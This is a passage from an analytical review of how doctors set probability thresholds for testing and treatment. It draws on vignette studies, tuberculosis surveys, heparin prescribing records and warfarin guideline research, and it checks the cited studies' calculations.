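| Influenza | 4.5% | 32% | 55% | 68% |
| Heart attack and related emergencies | 3.8% | 0.7% | 76% | 58% |

Both groups wanted tests over a wider range of probabilities for a heart attack than for influenza, which is sensible, since a wrong diagnosis of a heart attack does more damage. Swiss doctors were far more willing than Americans to send a patient with possible flu home untested, and Americans wanted more certainty before accepting a diagnosis of heart attack. (The other two differences in the table could be due to chance.) Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the health systems may be responsible. They could make little sense of the answers about leg clots and urinary infections, which they blame on the wording of those vignettes.

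Surgeons also respond to the benefits and harms they perceive. *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty* (Yang, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025) describes a large survey by Sacks and colleagues in which surgeons were less likely to operate when they perceived greater risk, and more likely when they perceived greater benefit. But their estimates of the risks and benefits varied significantly, so two surgeons could follow the same rule and still treat the same patient differently.

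None of these researchers compared the doctors' thresholds with calculated ones. The results show that doctors' decisions change with the probability of disease and with what is at stake, but not whether doctors start treating at the point where benefits outweigh harms.

### The same chance of disease, a worse treatment

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested both questions most directly in *How do physicians decide to treat*. They gave six vignettes to 41 people, 39 of them practicing physicians. Three vignettes concerned a possible pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which 38 of the participants had treated. The other three concerned the possible return of acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer that only 16 had treated. The participants could not order further tests, so they had to choose whether to treat.

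In all three clot vignettes the chance of a clot was 50 percent. Only the balance between the treatment's benefit and its harm changed.

| Benefit compared with harm | Would treat the possible clot | Would treat the leukemia |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 88% |
| Medium | 98% | 66% |
| Low | 39% | 20% |

When the balance of benefits and harms worsened from medium to low, the share of participants who would treat a possible clot fell from 98 to 39 percent. The probability of disease had not changed, so they must have been responding to the benefits and harms. The leukemia results suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Those vignettes did not state the chance of relapse, but a specialist could tell from the details whether it was high or low, so participants may have been responding to that as well.

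This is good evidence that doctors raise their threshold when a treatment becomes less attractive. It may exaggerate how much they raise it, because every participant saw all three versions and very likely noticed what had changed, whereas a doctor on a ward sees one patient with one balance of benefit and harm.

### When the calculation always says "treat"

Djulbegovic and colleagues also checked whether the participants' decisions matched the threshold calculated from published figures on benefit and harm. Before the first vignette on each disease, they told participants to treat if the probability was above that threshold. They counted how many participants agreed with the calculation in each vignette.

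In the clot vignettes, 41, 40 and 16 of the 41 participants made the choice that agreed with the theory. In the leukemia vignettes, 36, 27 and 8 did. These are exactly the numbers who chose to treat, which is possible only if the calculated threshold was no higher than the probability of disease in all six vignettes. Treatment was therefore always the right choice under the theory, and a participant could have agreed with it every time by always treating, without reading the vignettes.

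The design could therefore detect undertreatment but not overtreatment. By the theory's standard, 25 of the 41 participants wrongly withheld treatment from the clot patient with the worst balance of benefit and harm, but none of the cases involved a patient who should have been left untreated. Treatment was right by that standard even in the medium case. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe that case as a sign of overtreatment, because nearly all the participants would treat when half of such patients have no clot.

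The researchers compared expected utility with two other models, one based on the regret a doctor expects to feel and the other on a mixture of intuition and calculation. Across the six vignettes, 168 of the participants' 246 decisions (68 percent) agreed with expected utility, 187 (76 percent) with the regret model and 208 (85 percent) with the mixed model.

The published comparison of these models probably swaps two odds ratios. It gives the mixed model an odds ratio of 1.75 (95 percent confidence interval 1.67 to 4.08) against expected utility and 2.61 (1.11 to 2.77) against the regret model. Dividing an odds ratio by the lower limit of its interval normally gives about the same number as dividing the upper limit by the odds ratio, and that holds here only if the two ratios are exchanged. The raw counts also point to a swap. The odds of agreement were 208 to 38 for the mixed model, 168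 to 78 for expected utility and 187 to 59 for the regret model, which gives the mixed model odds ratios of about 2.5 against expected utility and 1.7 against the regret model. The mixed model therefore beat expected utility by more than reported, and the regret model by less.

The three models were not tested on the same information, however. For expected utility, the researchers used benefits and harms from the medical literature. For the other two models, they also used each participant's own rating of how bad it would be to withhold a needed treatment and to give a needless one. The regret model's threshold has the same form as Pauker and Kassirer's, with those ratings in place of the published figures. In the clot vignette with the worst balance of benefits to harms, the median participant rated the two errors as almost equally bad, a ratio of 0.98. That gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 0.98),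 or 50.5 percent, when the chance of a clot was 50 percent. Doctors who applied the ordinary formula to their own values would have split fairly evenly over this patient. So the 25 who declined may have accepted the formula but disagreed with the researchers about how much harm the treatment does.

Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the departures from expected utility were not arithmetic errors, because the participants had been told the right threshold and 71 percent of them knew the principles of decision analysis. This argument is persuasive for the medium leukemia case, where a third of the participants declined to treat despite the advice. It is less persuasive for the cases with the worst balance of benefits and harms, where most of the disagreement arose. Participants received the advice before the first vignette, and the threshold had changed by the time they reached these cases.

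### Tuberculosis without proof

The gap between calculated and stated thresholds is larger in research on tuberculosis. Laboratories in poor countries often look for the bacteria by examining a patient's sputum under a microscope, a test that misses many cases. A doctor whose patient has a chronic cough and a negative result must decide whether to start treatment anyway.

Basinga and colleagues (2007) asked 18 clinicians and 10 public health specialists in Rwanda how likely tuberculosis would have to be before they treated such a patient. The researchers also asked about the deaths and illness that the disease and the drugs cause, and calculated thresholds from the answers and from published data. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014) ran a similar study of 242 mostly young doctors in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative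 pulmonary Tuberculosis*.

| Source of the threshold | Rwanda | South Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' direct judgment | 52.5% | 25% |
| Formula, with participants' estimates of illness and death, plus regret (and in Rwanda, cost) | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Formula, with participants' estimates of illness and death only | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Formula, with published figures on illness and death only | 2.7% | 5.9% |

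In the Rwandan study, the published figures made the benefit of treatment about 36 times its harm, which puts the threshold for treating at 1/(1 + 36), or 2.7 percent. In their 2017 review, Djulbegovic and colleagues put the doctors' threshold at 20 to 60 percent, but this range is based on the doctors' answers to an interviewer, and nobody checked whom they treated.

The participants' knowledge of tuberculosis doesn't explain the gap. In Rwanda, their own estimates of illness and death led to almost the same threshold as the published ones. The South Asian doctors did make one large mistake, estimating that the drugs would kill 0.7 percent of patients, about eight times the published figure of 0.09 percent. But putting all their estimates into the formula gave a threshold of 2.9 percent, lower than with the published data. De Rooij and colleagues observe in their review that the difference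 seems to arise when doctors combine the facts into a threshold.

Regret doesn't explain much of it either. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that taking regret into account raised the threshold from 2.7 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, but in the Rwandan calculation, regret and cost together raised it only to 11.9 percent. In South Asia, adding regret lowered the threshold from 2.9 to 2.0 percent, because the doctors said they would regret a death from withheld treatment more than a death from needless treatment.

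### How much depends on the question

Part of the gap may come from how researchers ask the question. The South Asian doctors rated how bad each error was on a scale of one to ten. Their median answers were 9 for leaving a sick patient untreated and 3 for treating a healthy one. Sreeramareddy and colleagues derived the "direct" threshold of 25 percent from this ratio of 3 to 1. The published figures imply a ratio of 16 to 1, but the most extreme answers on the scale, 10 and 1, give a ratio of only 10 to 1, which means a threshold of 9 percent. The interviewers allowed numbers above ten, but doctors were unlikely to use them.

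The median ratio also varied between countries, at 8 in India, 2 in Pakistan and 1.4 in Bangladesh. These ratios correspond to thresholds of 11, 33 and 42 percent. In an earlier study of four countries, doctors in Laos rated treating a healthy patient as a 10. Moreira and colleagues, who ran that study, suspected that this was because strict national rules required a positive microscope result before treatment. A doctor who has learned such a rule may be repeating it instead of weighing the harms.

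Even the same people can give different thresholds. For *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023), researchers asked panels how likely drug-resistant tuberculosis would have to be before they chose the drugs for it over the standard ones. One panel's threshold was 51 percent when it weighed the harms of the two possible errors and 36 percent when it responded to vignettes. Another panel's threshold dropped from 61 to 52 percent when its members repeated the weighing.

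The scale can't explain the Rwandan result, however, because those participants named a probability directly. And vignettes can also produce very high thresholds. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study by Boyles and colleagues, who gave doctors a series of imaginary patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, varied the probability, and worked out the treatment threshold from their decisions:

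| Patient | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital, possible tuberculosis outside the brain | 80% | 3.4% |
| Not in hospital, possible tuberculosis of the lungs | 75% | 29% |
| Possible tuberculous meningitis | 51% | 0% |

How much a patient stood to lose strongly influenced the doctors. For an unstable patient in hospital, their threshold was close to the 2 to 3 percent that researchers usually calculate for tuberculosis, so they had no general objection to treating people who probably didn't have the disease. They demanded far more certainty before treating stable patients. One likely reason is that a stable patient can come back next week, with more symptoms or fewer. The formula compares treating now with never treating, which makes treating now look better than it is when waiting is possible.

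### Is a threshold of 2.7 percent absurd?

Djulbegovic and colleagues think that treating at 2.7 percent "can hardly be considered a rational course of action", because most patients near the threshold don't have tuberculosis. They think expected utility theory inherently leads to overtreatment, because regulators approve only drugs whose benefits exceed their harms and doctors think of most tests as harmless. The calculated thresholds will therefore be low, and doctors who follow them will test and treat too much.

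Treating patients who have a 2.7 percent chance of tuberculosis is more reasonable than it sounds. Among 1,000 such patients, an average of 27 have the disease, and about 15 of those would die without treatment, according to the figures Sreeramareddy and colleagues collected. Treating all 1,000 would kill about one and cause serious side effects in about 58. Many people would accept those side effects to save up to 15 lives. The 973 patients without tuberculosis would take drugs they didn't need, but nobody knows beforehand who they are. Treating patients above a correctly calculated threshold is not overuse, however many turn out not to have the disease, because the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm.

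The objection is stronger as a complaint that the calculation leaves out some consequences of treatment. De Rooij and colleagues accept this complaint, but they argue that when analysts count only deaths and illness, the fault lies with the analysts and not the theory. Treating many healthy people would also fill clinics that are already short of staff and money. And a patient with a 5 percent chance of tuberculosis probably has some other disease, which the doctor may miss after starting treatment for tuberculosis. These harms belong in the formula, and de Rooij and colleagues suggest that including them might make the calculated threshold match the doctors' intuitive one.

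It is possible to work out how large the omitted harms would have to be. Suppose that treating anyone, sick or healthy, has an additional cost $c$, measured on the same scale as $B$ and $H$. Treatment is then worthwhile if $pB - (1-p)H$ is greater than $c$, so the threshold becomes

$$p_{\text{treat}} = \frac{H + c}{H + B}$$

With $B$ = 36 and $H$ = 1, a threshold of 20 percent requires $c$ to be 6.4, more than six times the harm of the drugs to a healthy patient. A threshold of 52.5 percent requires $c$ to be 18.4. The other harms of treating one person would then equal about half the benefit of treating someone who has tuberculosis, which kills more than half of untreated patients. It is hard to believe that crowded clinics and missed diagnoses do that much harm.

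Money could account for some of it. The Rwandan clinicians' median estimates were $300 for a course of treatment and $5,000 for the value of a life, so treatment cost 6 percent of the value of a life. If treatment saves the 55 percent of tuberculosis patients who would otherwise die, it is worth its price only when the chance of tuberculosis is above 0.06/0.55, or 11 percent. The public health specialists gave lower figures, $20 and $500, but treatment still cost 4 percent of the value of a life, which gives a threshold of 7 percent. This rough calculation ignores side effects, but it comes close to the 11.9 percent that the researchers found when they included cost and regret.

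So the reply to Djulbegovic and colleagues is right in principle, and it makes a threshold of around 10 percent reasonable where drugs are scarce, but not one of 52.5 percent. At that level, unless waiting or further tests could help, doctors would leave many patients with a treatable disease untreated. A doctor who considers only the patient in the room and has free drugs has less reason to set the threshold even as high as 10 percent.

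### A low threshold need not mean treating everyone

Doctors also seem to overestimate how many more people they would treat if they lowered their threshold. *Why are clinicians reluctant to apply threshold theory?* (Van den Ende, Moreira and Bisoffi, 2010) reports that doctors in training sessions said halving the threshold would double the number of patients they treated. The researchers suspect that these doctors imagine patients' probabilities as spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Even if they were, halving a 20 percent threshold would raise the share of patients treated only from 80 to 90 percent. And after good tests, most patients are either very likely or very unlikely to have the disease. Suppose 700 patients in 1,000 have a 1 percent chance of tuberculosis and the other 300 have a 90 percent chance. Doctors would then treat the same 300 people at any threshold between 1 and 90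 percent.

Van den Ende and colleagues asked 41 people at a workshop on clinical research to draw the distribution of patients' probabilities of disease after testing. Only two drew the correct shape, high at both ends and low in the middle. Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*. Few patients are near the Rwandan threshold of 12 percent, so it doesn't mean that 88 percent of treated patients are healthy.

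But this depends on good tests and on where the doctor works. In *Effect of applying a treatment threshold in a population*, Van den Ende, Mugabekazi and colleagues (2010) estimated the probability of tuberculosis for each of 300 Rwandan patients with a chronic cough. With a threshold of 2.6 percent, which ignored cost and regret, doctors would have had to treat all 300, so the fear of treating everyone was justified in this clinic. The researchers calculated that where tuberculosis is less common, the same threshold would still lead to the least total harm to patients, but doctors would treat far fewer of them.

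Records from Uganda give some idea of what doctors do in practice. Decroo and colleagues discuss a study of patients with HIV whose sputum had tested negative under the microscope. Of these, 171 had a newer test, Xpert, which was positive in 19 and negative in 152. The test misses many cases, and Decroo and colleagues estimate that about 11 of the 152 had tuberculosis after all, or 7 percent. Doctors treated 18 of the patients with a positive result and 22 of those with a negative one. Leaving the other 130 untreated is what one would expect from a threshold of about 12 percent, and not from one of 2.7 percent. (The comparison is a loose one. The doctors could examine their patients, and they may have picked out the 22 who were most likely to be ill.)

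### Preventing clots in hospital

Better evidence on what doctors do comes from American hospitals. Patients who lie in bed for days can develop a venous thromboembolism, a clot in a deep vein or in the lungs. Injections of heparin, an anticoagulant, cut the risk by 46 percent but raise the risk of major bleeding by 65 percent. Under current guidelines, doctors should give heparin only to patients at "high risk" of a clot, but there is no stated probability above which the risk counts as high.

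Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, compared several ways of choosing that probability. They used the records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals, a statistical model that predicted each patient's risk of a clot, and a survey of 214 doctors. The next table includes their four main thresholds and the number of clots and major bleeds they would expect if doctors followed each one and gave no heparin to patients at high risk of bleeding.

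| Source of the threshold | Threshold | Patients above it | Clots and bleeds per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% | 15.1 |
| Decision analysis, including cost | 1.0% | 30% | 15.9 |
| Doctors' behavior | 1.25% | 26% | 16.0 |
| Doctors' survey answers | 5.4% | 3% | 17.4 |
| No heparin for anyone | – | – | 17.8 |

The first threshold is the clot risk above which heparin does more good than harm. The simple calculation used for rivaroxaban gives nearly the same result when applied to heparin's figures. The researchers estimate that treating every patient not at high risk of bleeding causes about 1.6 extra major bleeds per 1,000 people treated. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 0.16 percent divided by 0.46, or about 0.35 percent.

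The second threshold is the risk at which heparin costs $100,000 for each quality-adjusted life year it adds, a price that many American analysts consider acceptable. Cost changes the threshold a lot because heparin helps so few low-risk patients. If doctors lowered their threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 percent, they would treat about 830 more patients to prevent one more clot or bleed.

Here, too, a low threshold means treating everyone, since no patient's predicted risk was below 0.3 percent. The case for this is much weaker than it is for tuberculosis, a far deadlier disease. But the objection is that it takes money and effort, not that it harms patients. When only clots and bleeds are counted, treating everyone not at high risk of bleeding gives the best result in the table.

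### What doctors say they would do

The doctors' own answers put the threshold far higher. Mittman and colleagues asked them what probability of a clot they would consider high risk, and the median answer was 5 percent. The doctors answered on a scale from 0 to 10 percent, and its midpoint of 5 percent may have influenced their answers. They also may not have taken "high risk" to mean "risky enough to treat".

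The second question avoided both problems by asking doctors to write in the largest number of patients they would be willing to treat to prevent one clot. The median was 50. To turn this into a threshold, Mittman and colleagues say they divided 1 by 50 and then by heparin's effectiveness of 46 percent. That comes to 4.3 percent, but they report 5.4 percent. The difference probably comes from an earlier draft, also called *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, which used a figure of 37 percent for heparin's effectiveness. Dividing 1/50 by 0.37 gives 5.4 percent, so the researchers seem to have updated the effectiveness but not the result. The correction changes little, since 4.3 percent is still more than four times the higher of the two calculated thresholds.

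At a threshold of 5.4 percent, only about 3 percent of patients would have qualified for heparin if the doctors had acted on what they said. In fact, 61 percent received it.

### What the same hospitals did

Mittman and colleagues looked for a threshold in the doctors' behavior by fitting a curve relating each patient's predicted risk to the chance of receiving heparin. They took the threshold to be the risk at which that chance was one half, which was 1.25 percent. This would put the doctors' threshold close to the 1.0 percent from the decision analysis that included costs.

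The figure is hard to reconcile with the 61 percent, however. Only 26 percent of patients had a risk above 1.25 percent. If treatment becomes more likely as risk rises, each of the other 74 percent had a less than even chance of getting heparin. Even if doctors had treated everyone above 1.25 percent and just under half of the rest, the total would have been about 26 + 37 = 63 percent, barely more than the actual 61 percent. The kind of curve the researchers fitted can't produce that pattern, because if it rises steeply just above 1.25 percent, it also drops steeply just below. Given the average and median risks they report, a rising curve that crosses one half at 1.25 percent would mean that doctors treated roughly half of all patients at most.

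The doctors' real threshold was therefore probably lower. If they had treated the 61 percent of patients at the highest risk, the cutoff would have been below the median risk of about 0.7 percent. They tended to treat patients at higher risk, though not strictly in order of risk. Among patients who received heparin, 1.4 percent still had a clot, compared with 0.6 percent of those who didn't receive it.

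Whether these doctors gave too much heparin or too little depends on whether cost counts. If cost is ignored, everyone except the 13 percent at high risk of bleeding should have had it, so the doctors treated too few patients. Once cost is included, at most 30 percent should have had it, so they treated about twice as many as they should have.

The hospitals' habits may also reflect pressure from the institution as much as the doctors' own judgment. Mittman and colleagues point out that hospitals have spent decades on campaigns and quality measures that encourage heparin use. A doctor who thinks 200 patients are too many to treat to prevent one clot may still order heparin because the hospital expects it.

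The Cleveland doctors sounded much more reluctant to treat in a survey than they were in practice. The Rwandan figure of 52.5 percent also comes from an interview, so the doctors who gave it may treat many patients whose chance of tuberculosis is well below that. The Ugandan records are at least consistent with this.

An average threshold close to the calculated one can also hide some doctors who act much too soon and others who act much too late. The Cleveland doctors' answers about how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot ranged from 1 to 1,000, even after the researchers removed two extreme replies. *Negative Tests and the Efficiency of Medical Care* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2014) found variation in practice too, using Medicare records from 2000 to 2009. Doctors differed greatly in how readily they ordered scans for lung clots in patients at the same risk. Those who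 ordered more scans found fewer clots per scan, as one would expect if their thresholds were lower.

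## Do doctors who depart from guidelines know better?

A doctor who departs from a guideline may have noticed something about the patient that the guideline leaves out, or may be making a mistake. Medical records can't easily show which, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice. A team of economists and a physician studied this question in one common decision, whether to give an anticoagulant to a patient with atrial fibrillation. They first concluded that most departures made patients worse off. In 2025 they found that whether this is true depends on how much the drug harms frail patients, which the trials don't establish.

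### A score that counts only strokes

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that about one in four adults over 40 will develop. It makes a stroke five times as likely, and about 5 percent of untreated patients have one each year. Warfarin, for decades the standard anticoagulant, prevents about 68 percent of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding, including bleeding in the brain.

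Suppose warfarin causes a major bleed in 1.9 percent of patients a year, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke. By the calculation used earlier for rivaroxaban, warfarin is worthwhile if the patient's yearly risk of stroke is above 0.019/0.68, or 2.8 percent. For a frail patient in whom it causes twice as many bleeds, the threshold is 5.6 percent. The doctor therefore needs to know the patient's risk of bleeding as well as the risk of stroke.

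The best-known guidelines were based on the risk of stroke and gave doctors no rule for taking bleeding into account. They used the CHADS2 score, which gives a patient one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure (hypertension), an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for a previous stroke. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 3. In 2006 the American College of Cardiology became the first specialist society to base its advice on the score. It recommended an anticoagulant for patients with 2 points or more, aspirin for those with none, and either for those with 1.

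### The case for following the guideline

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 113,000 patients whom the US Veterans Health Administration newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation between 2002 and 2013. They searched the notes of nearly 5,800 doctors for each doctor's first mention of CHADS2, and assumed the doctor began using it then. Before that mention, doctors treated about half of their patients, with little regard for the score. Afterward, they treated low-scoring patients about 5 percentage points less often and high-scoring patients about 2 points more often. The doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases.

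To find out whether the departures did harm, the researchers estimated how much each kind of patient gains from warfarin. They applied a machine-learning method called a causal forest to the records of eight randomized trials. The method repeatedly divides patients into groups by characteristics such as age and weight and compares treated with untreated patients in each group. For strokes, predictions made from some of the trials held in the others. Warfarin lowered stroke risk by an estimated 2.7 percentage points for the typical patient with a score of 0 and 10.1 points for the typical patient with a score of 4 or more. For bleeding, the method found no differences between patients that held up from one trial to another, so the researchers assumed that warfarin adds 1.9 points to everyone's risk of bleeding.

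The next table applies these estimates to 10,000 of the veterans for one year.

| Policy | Strokes prevented | Bleeds caused |
|---|---|---|
| What doctors did (half of patients treated) | 370 | 93 |
| Same number treated, highest CHADS2 scores first | 440 | 93 |
| Same number treated, greatest predicted benefit first | 460 | 93 |
| Treat everyone | 745 | 186 |

Doctors treated 49.8 percent of patients and prevented 49.8 percent of the preventable strokes, no better than if they had chosen patients at random. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 18 percent more strokes, and choosing by predicted benefit would have prevented 24 percent more. If every doctor had known the score but been free to ignore it, the ratio of strokes prevented to bleeds caused would have improved by only 1 percent.

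The comparison holds the number of treated patients fixed, so it can't show whether doctors treated too few people. If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, treating everyone is by far the best policy in the table. Even a typical patient with a score of 0 would gain more from the drug (2.7 points) than they would lose (1.9). So if these estimates are right, the doctors' main mistake was treating too few people, and the guideline was also wrong to advise aspirin for patients with a score of 0.

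The 24 percent figure comes from a 2021 revision. The original paper, *Mastering the Art of Cookbook Medicine* (2020), put the figure at 47 percent, or 38 percent based on strokes alone. The 47 percent also relied on predicted differences in bleeding, which the later versions dropped. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) lowered the 24 percent to 22. The estimated gain from following CHADS2 itself was 13 percent in the 2020 version, 18 percent in 2021 and 14 percent in 2022.

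### Did the doctors know something?

Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the trials didn't record. Abaluck and colleagues looked for signs of this in three ways. First, the trials recorded several facts outside the CHADS2 score that predict a patient's benefit, such as body weight and smoking, but doctors barely responded to them. The researchers also worked out from the veterans' records what sort of patient doctors prefer to treat, and found that trial patients of that sort gained no more than the causal forest already predicted. Finally, they added many facts doctors say they consider, including falls, dizziness, alcohol abuse and past bleeds, but these explained little of who got the drug.

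This is reasonable evidence that doctors made poor use of the facts in the records. It is weaker evidence about how well they used facts that nobody wrote down, such as how unsteady a patient looked when walking in. The number of "strokes prevented" by the doctors is also predicted from recorded facts, not counted from what happened to their patients. If a doctor correctly sensed that one of two patients with similar records would do badly on warfarin, the calculation would not reflect it. The researchers acknowledge that they would then have understated how well doctors did.

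On these estimates, doctors' reluctance to treat frail patients doesn't explain the result either. Among patients with a similar risk of dying, doctors still did only 1 percent better than chance. A 2003 survey by Gross and colleagues, which the researchers cite, suggests that doctors take bleeding very seriously but overestimate how often it happens. Their estimates of how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain were more than ten times too high. Their view of the bleeding risk affected whether they recommended warfarin, but how much they thought the drug would help did not.

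### What if frail patients bleed more?

The assumption that warfarin adds the same risk of bleeding for everyone came from trials that found no differences between patients. But the trials may have been too small to detect differences, and they included few of the patients for whom differences would matter most. In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, a 2025 conference presentation, the same team (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues) estimated that veterans' average risk of a major bleed without treatment was 5.0 percent, compared with 2.7 percent in the trials. Veterans at high risk of bleeding also tended to be those whose stroke risk warfarin would reduce most (a correlation of about 0.4).

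So the researchers evaluated the guideline under two assumptions: that the harm from bleeding is unrelated to the benefit, and that the harm is proportional to the patient's underlying risk of bleeding, as it would be if warfarin doubled everyone's risk. An invented example shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Half of the patients have a low score and a 2 percent risk of bleeding, and half have a high score and an 8 percent risk. The table gives the effects of treating 100 patients of each kind.

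| | Strokes prevented | Bleeds caused, if the same for everyone | Bleeds caused, if proportional to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| High score | 5 | 4 | 6.4 |

If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, the doctor should treat only the high-scoring patients when the harm is the same for everyone, as the guideline advises, but only the low-scoring ones when the harm is proportional to risk. The average harm is 4 bleeds per 100 patients in both columns, so a trial that reported only the average could not show which policy was right.

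Among 10,000 such patients, following the guideline prevents 250 strokes. It causes 200 bleeds if the harm is the same for everyone and 320 if it is proportional to risk. Treating half of the patients at random prevents 200 strokes and causes 200 bleeds under either assumption. A cautious doctor who treats 60 percent of the low-scoring patients and 40 percent of the high-scoring ones prevents 190 strokes. That doctor causes 200 bleeds under the first assumption, a worse result than random selection, but only 176 under the second, a better result than either random selection or the guideline.

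The veterans' doctors were also generally more likely to treat patients with more to gain and less likely to treat those at high risk of bleeding, though they varied widely. Abaluck and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of doctors did better than the CHADS2 score if harm is proportional to bleeding risk, but none did if harm is unrelated to benefit. The results differ because not treating patients who are likely to bleed protects them in the first case but needlessly exposes them to strokes in the second.

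If harm is proportional to risk, the guideline may do worse than choosing patients at random, so doctors can beat it without choosing well. The 90 percent figure shows only that a rule based on strokes alone can be worse than the rough judgment of a doctor who also worries about bleeding.

### Which assumption is right?

The trials can't settle this. By comparing trials, the researchers estimated that harm from the drug is 0.3 points higher for each additional percentage point of underlying bleeding risk. But the margin of error, about −0.5 to 1.1, includes both zero, which would mean that frail patients suffer no more harm than others, and one, which would mean that the drug doubles everyone's risk.

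A comparison within the trials gives some support to the view that harm rises with risk. The researchers used the veterans' records to predict which trial patients were at higher risk of bleeding. These patients bled more than the others if they took an anticoagulant, but not if they were untreated. Taken at face value, this means the drug did more harm to high-risk patients. But the predictions were meant to identify who would bleed without treatment, and they failed to do so in the trials, so it is hard to know what they measured.

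It still seems likely that harm rises with risk, since it would be surprising if a drug that stops blood from clotting were no more dangerous to people who already bleed easily. The guideline could be wrong even if harm isn't exactly proportional to risk. In the invented example, the high-scoring patients are better off without the drug if the truth lies at least about two fifths of the way from the first assumption to the second.

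The benefit is uncertain as well. Treating all the veterans would have prevented 745 strokes per 10,000 according to the 2021 revision, but about 410 according to the 2025 presentation. An analysis reported by Medical Xpress (2018) used CHA2DS2-VASc, a later score that changes the points for age and adds vascular disease. It supported prescribing warfarin only to patients with 3 points or more when it used stroke rates from an American study, but to everyone when it used rates from Danish records. The best cutoff was lower for newer anticoagulants, which cause less bleeding in the brain. Very few of the veterans took these drugs, so the findings about their doctors may not apply to doctors who prescribe them.

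### Choosing patients without knowing

Abaluck and colleagues also used maximin, the worst-case rule, to look for a way of choosing patients that would do reasonably well under either assumption. The resulting method selects patients whose average bleeding risk is the same as that of all patients, so the number of bleeds is the same whichever assumption is true. Within that limit, it can favor the patients who gain most. Selecting a high-scoring patient who is unlikely to bleed means that another high-scoring patient who is more likely to bleed can be selected too.

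The rule that is best under one assumption can do worse than chance under the other, though for the veterans such rules did slightly better than chance. A rule that ranks patients only by strokes prevented looked 24 percent better than the doctors in the earlier analysis, but using it is risky because the assumption behind it may be wrong.

The researchers then ranked patients by how likely doctors as a group were to treat them. This averages out the habits of individual doctors, some of whom prescribe to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone. In a talk abstract also titled *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Chan reports that this "wisdom of the crowds" ranking does better than strictly following the known guidelines, when each is judged by its worse result. So doctors as a group may have a sound idea of who should get the drug, even though each applies it erratically. According to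 the presentation, however, nobody has shown that following the crowd would improve patients' health.

### Trials leave out the patients most at risk

In cancer, as in atrial fibrillation, trial patients are healthier than the people who later take the drug. In *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025) studied cancer drugs using cancer registries linked to Medicare records. They predicted each patient's risk of being hospitalized with a serious complication, such as an infection or kidney failure, from age, sex, frailty and other illnesses.

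The drugs don't necessarily do more harm to patients with a high predicted risk of complications, because frail patients go into hospital more often anyway. To isolate the drugs' effect, the researchers looked at patients who started treatment between three and six months after diagnosis, and compared those who had just started a drug with those who were about to. Starting a drug added about 2.4 percentage points to the monthly risk of such a hospital stay, which had been about 1 percent. About half of the predicted difference in risk between patients came from differences in how much the drugs harmed them.

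The researchers then compared 852 participants in 112 trials with other patients who had the same type and stage of cancer.

| | Low-risk patient (10th percentile) | High-risk patient (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of a hospital stay, per month of treatment | 1.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Chance of taking part in a trial | 0.8% | 0.2% |

On average, the drugs would do 15 percent more harm to the patients they are meant for than to those in the trials. That amounts to one extra hospital stay a year for every 25 patients treated. The true gap is probably wider, since the study covered only people over 65, and trials also enroll too few people that age.

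Enrolling the right mix of ages, sexes and races would not fix this. When the researchers adjusted for all three, the link between a patient's risk and the chance of joining a trial weakened by only about a fifth. They propose that companies report the predicted risk of the patients they enroll alongside that of the patients they expect to treat. Enrollment that matched the population would also make it easier to study frail patients separately. The researchers calculate that a trial to measure harm in the riskiest 30 percent of patients would then need half as many participants as the roughly 2,270 it needs today.

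These results are about toxic cancer drugs, and warfarin may behave differently. But they show that harm can rise steeply with a patient's underlying risk, and that trials enroll few of the high-risk patients needed to detect this. A doctor therefore has a sound general reason to hesitate before giving a frail patient a drug that worked in trials, but can't tell from these results how large the extra harm is or whether it outweighs the benefit.

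### Can doctors beat the average?

A more direct test would compare how doctors' patients fare with how they would have fared if they had all received the treatment that did best in a trial. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, work out what such a comparison can show. It needs three average outcomes for the same population: if everyone is treated, if nobody is, and under usual care, where doctors decide. The usual-care average includes the effect of anything doctors noticed, whether or not they wrote it down, because it comes from what happened to their patients.

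If usual care beats both treating everyone and treating nobody, doctors as a group are adding something, and a patient does better on average by following their advice. The harder case is when usual care falls between the two. Suppose treating everyone is best. Some doctors may still do better than that by picking out the few patients whom the treatment would harm, while others do so badly that they drag the average down. Shahn and Stensrud show how common the good doctors can be. If no doctor does worse than treating nobody,

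$$\text{share of visits} \le \frac{V_{\text{usual}} - V_{\text{none}}}{V_{\text{all}} - V_{\text{none}}}$$

where each $V$ is an average utility and the share is that of visits to doctors who do at least as well as treating everyone. The reasoning is short. If the good doctors achieve at least $V_{\text{all}}$ and the rest at least $V_{\text{none}}$, too many good doctors would push the average above what usual care achieves.

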